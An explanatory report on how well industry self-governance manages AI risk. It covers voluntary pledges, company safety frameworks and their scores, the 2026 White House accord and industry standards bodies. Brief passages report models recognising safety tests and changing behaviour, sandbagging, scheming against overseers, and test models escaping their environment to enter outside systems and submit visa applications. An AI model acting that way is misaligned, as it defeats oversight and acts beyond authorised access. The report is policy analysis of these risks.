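# How well industry self-governance manages AI risk

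## What is industry self-governance of AI risk, and what would count as success?

Industry self-governance of AI risk means that companies manage the dangers of AI systems through rules they write, adopt or enforce themselves, alone or together, without a legal duty to do so. It includes the safety policies that single developers publish, the promises that groups of developers make to governments, and the standards bodies they found. Much of the control over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes this form. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,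 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

The usual case for leaving rules to companies is that law moves slowly and that companies know their own systems best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) adds that companies can try different ways of meeting a promise and can apply one approach across countries whose laws differ. The case against is that companies writing their own rules have a reason to make them lenient. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the British government, found support for both arguments. Industry expertise can improve a scheme's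 design, but benchmarks tend to be lower where companies strongly influence them.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rule

Schemes differ in how much the state does. McEntaggart and colleagues use a scale that Bartle and Vass devised in 2005. At its weak end, "tacit" schemes have no statutory basis and little government involvement. "Facilitated" schemes have government encouragement or endorsement but not the full force of statute. "Devolved" and "delegated" schemes use legal powers handed over by a parliament or public authority. In "co-operative" schemes, the regulator and the regulated companies run statutory rules together. The term "co-regulation" covers arrangements in which industry helps to write or run the rules while the state approves, supervises or enforces them.

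For AI it helps to split the work into tasks, because a company can hand one of them to outsiders and keep the rest.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company, sometimes with testers it picks | The company |
| Joint pledge | Companies, often with a government | Each signatory, or auditors it hires | Nobody, beyond critics and customers |
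| Industry body | The body and its members | The body, or auditors it certifies | The body, if members give it the power |
| Multi-stakeholder standard | Companies with researchers, civil society or governments | The user, or an outside certifier | Customers who demand it |
| Code backed by law | Industry and outside experts, under a public authority | The public authority | The public authority |

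Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities, is a rule that one company set for itself. The September accord is a joint pledge. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, would be an industry body. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with input from companies and researchers, is a multi-stakeholder standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is tied to law because developers can use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

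A company that does all three jobs can change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had made their published safety policies vaguer or weaker between versions without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because it wanted weaker commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, but the decision was still its own. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers as "failing" on four of six tests drawn from political theory, the worst result among six arrangements for governing AI. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost acknowledges that the commitments' voluntary design may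 explain the failures just as well as the power of the models does. If anything, that makes the result more informative about self-governance.

An industry body could take over some of the checking and enforcement from individual companies. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies first wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft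 executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

Enforcement of the September accord is just as unsettled. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. In December the task force and the six companies agreed dates for the first steps. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls those deadlines binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

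At the other end of the scale, the state has real powers, but companies still draft much of the text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an EU law that relies more heavily on technical standards and codes of practice than earlier European product rules did, and that gives industry a large role in shaping both.

Voluntary government review of AI models is distinct from self-regulation, though people often group the two together. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government limited access to certain models before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such review lets the two sides exchange information, whereas accountability usually needs a standard, an independent evaluation and a way to judge conduct against the standard. BBB National Programs runs self-regulatory schemes and so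 has an interest in this distinction, but it is sound, because a company cannot be in breach where no requirement has been set.

### Which risks the schemes deal with

Misuse means that someone uses a model to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Bias means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others, as a hiring tool does if it marks down women. Fraud means that criminals use AI to deceive people, say with a cloned voice, or that companies lie about what their AI can do.

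Company safety frameworks, the published policies on severe risks from frontier models, deal mainly with misuse and loss of control, and the September accord has a similar emphasis. General ethics principles and management standards such as NIST's deal more with bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whose sources on the subject date from 2018, describes the early principles as welcome but non-binding, rather abstract and often concerned with matters other than discrimination. Some wider pledges cover fraud by criminals, such as the 2023 White House commitments, which included work on marking AI-generated content. Ordinary consumer law is the main tool against false claims by companies. BBB National Programs cites Federal Trade Commission cases over unsubstantiated AI claims by DoNotPay and Air AI.

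A scheme may therefore manage one risk well and do nothing about another. The evidence available to judge it also depends on the risk. An auditor can count the biased decisions in a year of loan applications, but a mass-casualty attack may never happen, with or without the scheme, so evaluators have to look at what companies do beforehand.

### From joining to reduced harm

For a scheme to reduce harm, companies must join it, its rule must ask for something useful, the companies must comply, complying must make them do more than they would have done anyway, and the extra effort must work. Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model that is very good at writing software. Its rivals have drawn up a pledge on testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks.

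Larkfield may not sign. Its rivals would then test their models, and attackers would use Larkfield's instead. Low participation has made real schemes fail, and McEntaggart and colleagues cite the self-regulation of food marketing to children as an example. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are missing from the September accord's list of signatories. Sometimes it is hard even to tell who has joined. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies that contributed to the principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III convened, while LaCasse refers to signatories.

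Suppose Larkfield does sign, but the pledge only commits members to "consider cyber risks where appropriate". Larkfield could meet that commitment with a memo written in an afternoon. Soft wording draws companies in, and small improvements by many members can be worth more than large improvements by a few, but it can also leave a rule that requires nothing. The December deadlines oblige the accord's signatories to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nothing specifies when the auditors must finish.

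A demanding pledge might require two weeks of tests by outside specialists before every release, and bar release if the model can break into a well-defended network by itself. If Larkfield signs in good faith but cuts the tests to three days after a competitor launches early, it has failed to comply. Outsiders can often catch this kind of failure by comparing the promise with the public record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did this for 16 companies, using 30 indicators for each.

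Larkfield could also run the full two weeks of tests every time because its biggest customer, a bank, had already written the same tests into its contract. Larkfield would then be complying fully with a pledge that had not changed its behavior.

Even if Larkfield changes its conduct, harm may not fall. If the company delays its model by a month, attackers could use a free one from a developer outside the pledge. The tests may also miss the danger. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80 per cent accuracy, and warns that models adjust their behaviour when they recognise one. Larkfield's model could therefore behave well when the specialists test it but badly when other people use it.

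### The additional effect

The bank's contract raises the hardest question in judging any voluntary scheme. Its additional effect is the change in behaviour that it causes, beyond what companies would have done without it:

additional effect = behaviour with the scheme − behaviour of the same companies, over the same period, without it

Suppose Larkfield fully tested four of its ten releases in the year before the pledge and nine of ten in the year after. If pressure from the bank would have raised the number to seven anyway, the pledge's additional effect is only two of the five extra releases. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the pledge, so they have to estimate it, and the obvious methods give wrong answers. A before-and-after comparison counts the bank's effect as part of the pledge's, and a comparison with companies that never signed includes differences that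 existed before anyone joined (a selection effect). An experiment would avoid both problems, but McEntaggart and colleagues found only one study with an experimental design.

Some AI pledges may change little, because the larger developers already do part of what they ask. Despite the failing grades, Rost credits these developers with testing protocols and red-teaming programmes that go beyond any legal requirement. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after release, and judged that the technology underlying fifteen of them was already in commercial production. A pledge to adopt those fifteen might only describe current practice, but it could still add something because, by Ansari's account, their reliability and resistance to attack vary considerably.

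People can also disagree about what "without it" means. Without the pledge, Larkfield might be under no rule at all, or under a law that legislators would otherwise have passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress in early December 2026, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If a pledge persuades Congress to wait, its additional effect could be negative. If it serves as a first draft of the law, its effect could be much larger than its own terms suggest, and the September accord says it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The threat of legislation also makes a pledge's effect harder to measure, because the threat can push companies to improve, and the pledge then gets the credit.

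A scheme can also affect companies that don't join it. BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards as a reference point for reasonable conduct. A pledge that Larkfield refused to sign might therefore still count against it in a lawsuit.

### Why public trust is a separate outcome

Outsiders see a company sign a pledge, but they rarely see its tests and cannot see what it would have done without the pledge. Signing can therefore build trust even when the later steps fail. If Larkfield puts the pledge's badge on its website but skips the testing, its customers may relax their own precautions, in which case the scheme has made them less safe. Critics of the early AI principles called the political version of this "ethics washing". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the scholar Wagner, who feared that ethics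 had become the "easy" or "soft" option for those unable or unwilling to regulate.

Larkfield might also fail in the opposite way, running excellent tests under a strict pledge but winning no trust, because the public has never heard of the pledge or assumes that companies cannot police themselves. A good scheme that nobody trusts will struggle to recruit companies. According to McEntaggart and colleagues, reputation draws companies into a scheme only where enough of the people who matter to them know of the scheme and think well of it.

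The Dumfries House Principles state trust in AI as an aim, and BBB National Programs expects responsible AI with independent oversight to increase that trust. Neither offers evidence that its approach will do so. People may also trust a scheme that doesn't deserve it, so judging success requires evidence of how companies behave, whether people trust the scheme, and whether that trust rises and falls with companies' behaviour.

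### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute publishes the Asilomar AI Principles |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| May 2019 | OECD countries adopt AI principles |
| January 2023 | NIST releases the AI Risk Management Framework |
| July 2023 | First companies make the White House Voluntary Commitments; four developers found the Frontier Model Forum |
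| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy; Canada launches a voluntary code on generative AI |
| October 2023 | G7 countries issue a code of conduct for AI developers |
| May 2024 | Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| September 2024 | Companies make White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse |
| July 2025 | EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
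| June 2026 | US executive order sets up voluntary pre-release review |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms work on an industry standards body |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the AI task force |
| 3 December 2026 | White House publishes the accord's first deadlines |
| 4 December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles |

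## What have AI companies promised, and how do the codes work?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI developers signed, reported on or helped to write six prominent joint codes. The codes differ in how much each company decides for itself and whether anyone outside the company checks the result.

| Code | Who took it on | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Nobody named |
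| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Open to any developer; about twenty organisations reported on it in 2025 | Nobody; the OECD publishes the organisations' own answers |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, a few more later | Nobody named |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies by August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office |
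| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | An auditor that each company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Participants from at least six large companies, with no list of signatories | Nobody |

### The White House list and the G7 code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments, which consisted of eight promises. The Biden-Harris Administration announced them in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which listed them under the headings of safety, security and trust.

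Under safety, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, lists four promises under trust: to develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on risks to society, and use advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

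That final promise is hardly a safeguard, and most of the others commit companies to an activity without specifying how much of it they must do. A company keeps the red-teaming promise whether it tests a model for two days or two months. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those already on the market in mid-2023. Some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

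In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a longer list, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. It includes most of the items on the White House list. Developers should also watch for misuse after release, publish their risk-management policies, support common technical standards and protect personal data and intellectual property. Companies do not sign this code, but since February 2025 they have been able to fill in a questionnaire about it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects the answers and posts them online. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that responded in the first year. Readers can compare the answers, but the OECD does not audit them.

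### Seoul and the EU code

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), each company would assess the risks of its models, define thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable unless reduced, and identify and apply measures to reduce it. If no measure could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

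This was the strongest promise developers had made jointly, but each company sets its own thresholds. Signatories must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess risks, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

The signatories came from several continents and included Zhipu AI of China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, found published frameworks from twelve developers and named six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of safety commitments in 2024. By Pistillo's account, these also included defining risk baselines and managing risk throughout a system's life.

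The EU built the same device into its Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission from September 2024 to July 2025. More than a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts, and model developers had workshops of their own with the experts. The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Developers document how they built a model and what it can do, for regulators and for companies that build on it.
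- **Copyright.** Developers adopt a copyright policy and respect the signals that website owners use to keep their material out of training data.
- **Safety and security.** Developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework, apply it and report serious incidents.

The safety chapter leaves companies less discretion than the Seoul commitments do. Signatories must consider four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must normally bring in independent evaluators. They also send their framework to the AI Office, a public authority that can check it against the code. Pistillo, writing when the code was in its second draft, noted that signatories would have to describe, step by step, how a model could cause each harm and give their best estimate of when the risk might arise. Few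 companies had volunteered that much detail in their own frameworks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, as did Nvidia, which was not among the EU code's first signatories. No regulator enforces the accord, though neither company has given that as the reason for the difference.

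### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. If tests show that a model has one of these abilities, the company must add the protection or stop. Pistillo calls this "evaluation-gated scaling", because a model must pass a test before the company may make it bigger or release it.

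Companies use a model's abilities as a stand-in for its risk because abilities are easier to measure. Nobody can measure the chance that a new model will lead to a disastrous cyberattack next year, but a tester can find out whether the model breaks into a practice network. SaferAI describes the ideal rule as a pair of numbers, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. A company might decide that once a model completes half of a set of intrusion tasks, its filters must block 99 per cent of requests for help with real intrusions.

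A clause in the version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework that SaferAI scored shows how this works in practice and how much is left for the company to decide.

Meta first selects the risks it will cover. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Meta included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It applies the criteria itself, and SaferAI found that it did not explain why other risks failed to meet them.

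One outcome on Meta's list, labelled "Cyber 1", is an automated attack that compromises a whole corporate-scale network protected by best practice, such as one with every software update installed and a second login step for every user. A model reaches Meta's highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such an attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk. If a rival's model already enables the attack, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. Several developers measure risk against their competitors in this way, and SaferAI warns that standards across the industry could fall as a result.

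Testers could then see whether the model can break into a practice network. Meta chooses the network, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts. The clause gives no success rate, so Meta also has to decide how to judge a model that breaks in once in fifty tries. A company that tested lightly would also be less likely to notice a model hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

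If a model reaches the threshold, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and protects the model against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" let the company weigh protection against cost. A lower threshold covers models that would significantly help an attacker without making the whole attack possible. Meta does not release such a model until it has reduced the risk.

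The last step is to pause development. Meta stops developing a model that reaches its highest risk level, but Meta itself decides whether the model has reached that level and, later, whether its safeguards are good enough to resume. Other developers also make these decisions themselves. According to SaferAI, it is unclear at most developers who has the final decision or a veto, and many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing. Anthropic, as noted above, has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

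The clause is still useful despite this discretion, because "Cyber 1" is concrete enough that an outside tester with access to the model could challenge Meta's conclusion.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and discretionary wording scored lower than a firm promise. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

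Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent overall.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
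|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The figure of 54 per cent is more informative than the low median. SaferAI set a deliberately ambitious standard, and companies that have worked on the problem for a few years were bound to compare poorly with the nuclear industry. A company has less excuse for leaving out a commitment that a direct competitor has already made. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow practices from other industries and need no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

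Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Every company scored 10 per cent or less on looking for kinds of danger nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had ready.

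These scores rate what companies promise on paper, so a careless company with a well-written policy will score higher than a careful one that publishes little. A framework can also earn credit for containing a threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at wider evidence of safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

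Some of the documents have also changed since they were scored. SaferAI gave its top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Readers can't measure progress by comparing these results with SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, because those covered all of a company's public documents and not just its framework.

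### The White House accord

The September accord deals mainly with governance, the part of the frameworks where SaferAI saw the most room for improvement. The two-page document commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Mascellino (2026) describes each layer in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The table adds the December deadlines that Stan lists.

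| Layer | What the company must do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
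| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways, a danger that no earlier joint pledge had singled out so plainly. Mascellino links this requirement to recent incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

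The accord is the only one of the voluntary pledges that requires every signatory to hire an outside auditor. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The weakness is that the company decides what is intended. If it sets an alarm to go off only in the most extreme cases, and the alarm does so, the control passes. The four layers include no common threshold, no duty to pause and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

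Some of these gaps may close. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord "is a start". The government is also adding to the accord. In October the White House task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces that instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk, including how to keep control of models and hold someone accountable for them. The report's 120-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the last of the accord's first deadlines, according to the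 timetable in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

Early opinions of the accord were divided. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

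### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the broadest and least demanding of the six codes. The Ditchley Foundation developed the text in confidential talks with people who had attended the King's meeting (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Unlike the EU code, the principles were not published in draft for public comment.

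Two of the ten principles describe the potential benefits of AI in work and education, and another calls it "an essential engine of human progress". Others state that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power should be accountable, that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Companies are unlikely to object to any of these statements.

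The notes on "practical implications" beneath each principle go further. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) picks out one under which people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check, for example, whether a patient denied treatment by an AI system can reach a human who is able to reverse the decision.

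Nobody has the job of checking whether companies follow the principles. Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles carry no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said that the company "welcomed" them, which is not a promise to follow them. Thesis9 sees indirect value in the document because campaigners and journalists can quote it when a company does the opposite. That would be easier if the companies had signed it.

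### Should the promises be more exact?

The most common complaint about all these codes is that their wording is vague. Companies reply, with some reason, that the science of measuring dangerous abilities is young and that a precise rule can go out of date within months. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's later models raised a danger the framework did not cover, that a model might scheme against the people in charge of it. Cohere left loss of control out of its framework, saying that research on the subject lacked mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen. Companies may also fear that an exact promise will be used against them in court, and California can already fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

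Vague promises are hard to check. One of OpenAI's early thresholds depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction. Pistillo notes that reasonable observers could disagree about what that means, and in practice the company's own interpretation would prevail. The British government has recommended a better test, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached the threshold.

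The immaturity of the science is a much stronger argument for letting companies revise their rules than for letting them write vague ones. A company can set an exact threshold and, if it turns out to be wrong, replace it with a dated note explaining why. Outsiders can then judge whether the change was an improvement. If the threshold is vague, the company can reinterpret it without telling anyone.

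But a precise number may only look rigorous when researchers do not yet know how to measure the danger, as with much of loss of control. Pistillo proposes breaking each dangerous ability into the smaller skills that a model would need first, and having standards bodies define those skills for every company. For the attack in Meta's clause, the skills might include finding a flaw in a program and moving from one machine to the next. Testers could check for each skill separately and notice the danger before a model has the full ability. Shared definitions would also stop each company from choosing its own measure, though international standards take years to agree and AI abilities can change a great deal in that time.

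Outside audits can make up for some vague wording, because an auditor can see what a company does as well as what it has published. SaferAI gives credit for such audits on some of its criteria. The accord's auditors will have this access too, but they can judge whether a control works "as intended" only if the company has written down in some detail what it intends.

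## How are the self-regulatory bodies and standards groups set up?

A body that several companies accept could write common thresholds to replace those each company now sets for itself. Two groups already publish guidance for AI developers, three companies are planning another body, and formal standards committees write rules that certifiers and regulators can use. The table compares them with FINRA, the US brokers' regulator that the three companies used as a model for their plan.

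| Body | Who may join | Who pays | Who votes | What it produces | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers that meet its criteria | Members | Members | Technical reports, shared warnings | No | No |
| Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities, media | Companies and foundations | A board designed to have as many non-company as company seats | Guidance | No | No |
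| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Probably industry | Undecided | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Undecided |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms, which must join by law | Members | A board with a majority of public governors | Binding rules, licences | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, which send experts | National bodies and the experts' employers | National bodies | Voluntary standards | No, but separate firms certify | No, but certifiers can withdraw a certificate |
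| European committee for the AI Act | European national standards bodies, which send experts | As above, with some EU money | National bodies | Standards that support the Act | No | No, but public authorities enforce the Act |

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the members do not include SpaceX's AI division or any startups or smaller companies.

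The Forum's technical reports cover the main parts of a safety framework: how to test for dangerous abilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to apply and how to use outside assessors. They mostly describe methods its members already use. This helps companies writing their first framework, but members don't have to follow the reports. Forum members score higher than other companies for keeping their promises, though this may be because more careful companies were the ones that joined.

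In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. This is probably the most useful thing the Forum does, because a trick that gets one model to give forbidden answers often works on others, and a warning from the first company to find it can protect the rest. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another or whether they act on the warnings.

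Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. This use of the Forum has little to do with public safety, although there is a security argument for it because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop the copying, which may explain why they were so willing to cooperate.

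The Partnership on AI is older and much broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. The founders reserved half the board seats for people from outside the companies. Early outside board members included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. More than a hundred organisations have since become partners. They have produced guidance on releasing powerful models and on synthetic media, including the labelling of AI-generated content.

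Equal numbers on the board did not give civil society equal influence over the companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which a group that included the technology's vendors was unlikely to endorse. Baidu, the only large Chinese company in the Partnership, left the same year, reportedly over cost.

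The Partnership can publish only what both companies and their critics will accept. The Forum has no critics among its members, so it can go into more technical detail, but no member has a reason to ask whether their shared practice is good enough.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its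 developer could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis expected the companies to help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Much of the industry liked the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised it, according to Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something tougher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his preferred model as a government agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis hoped the new body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls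 for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

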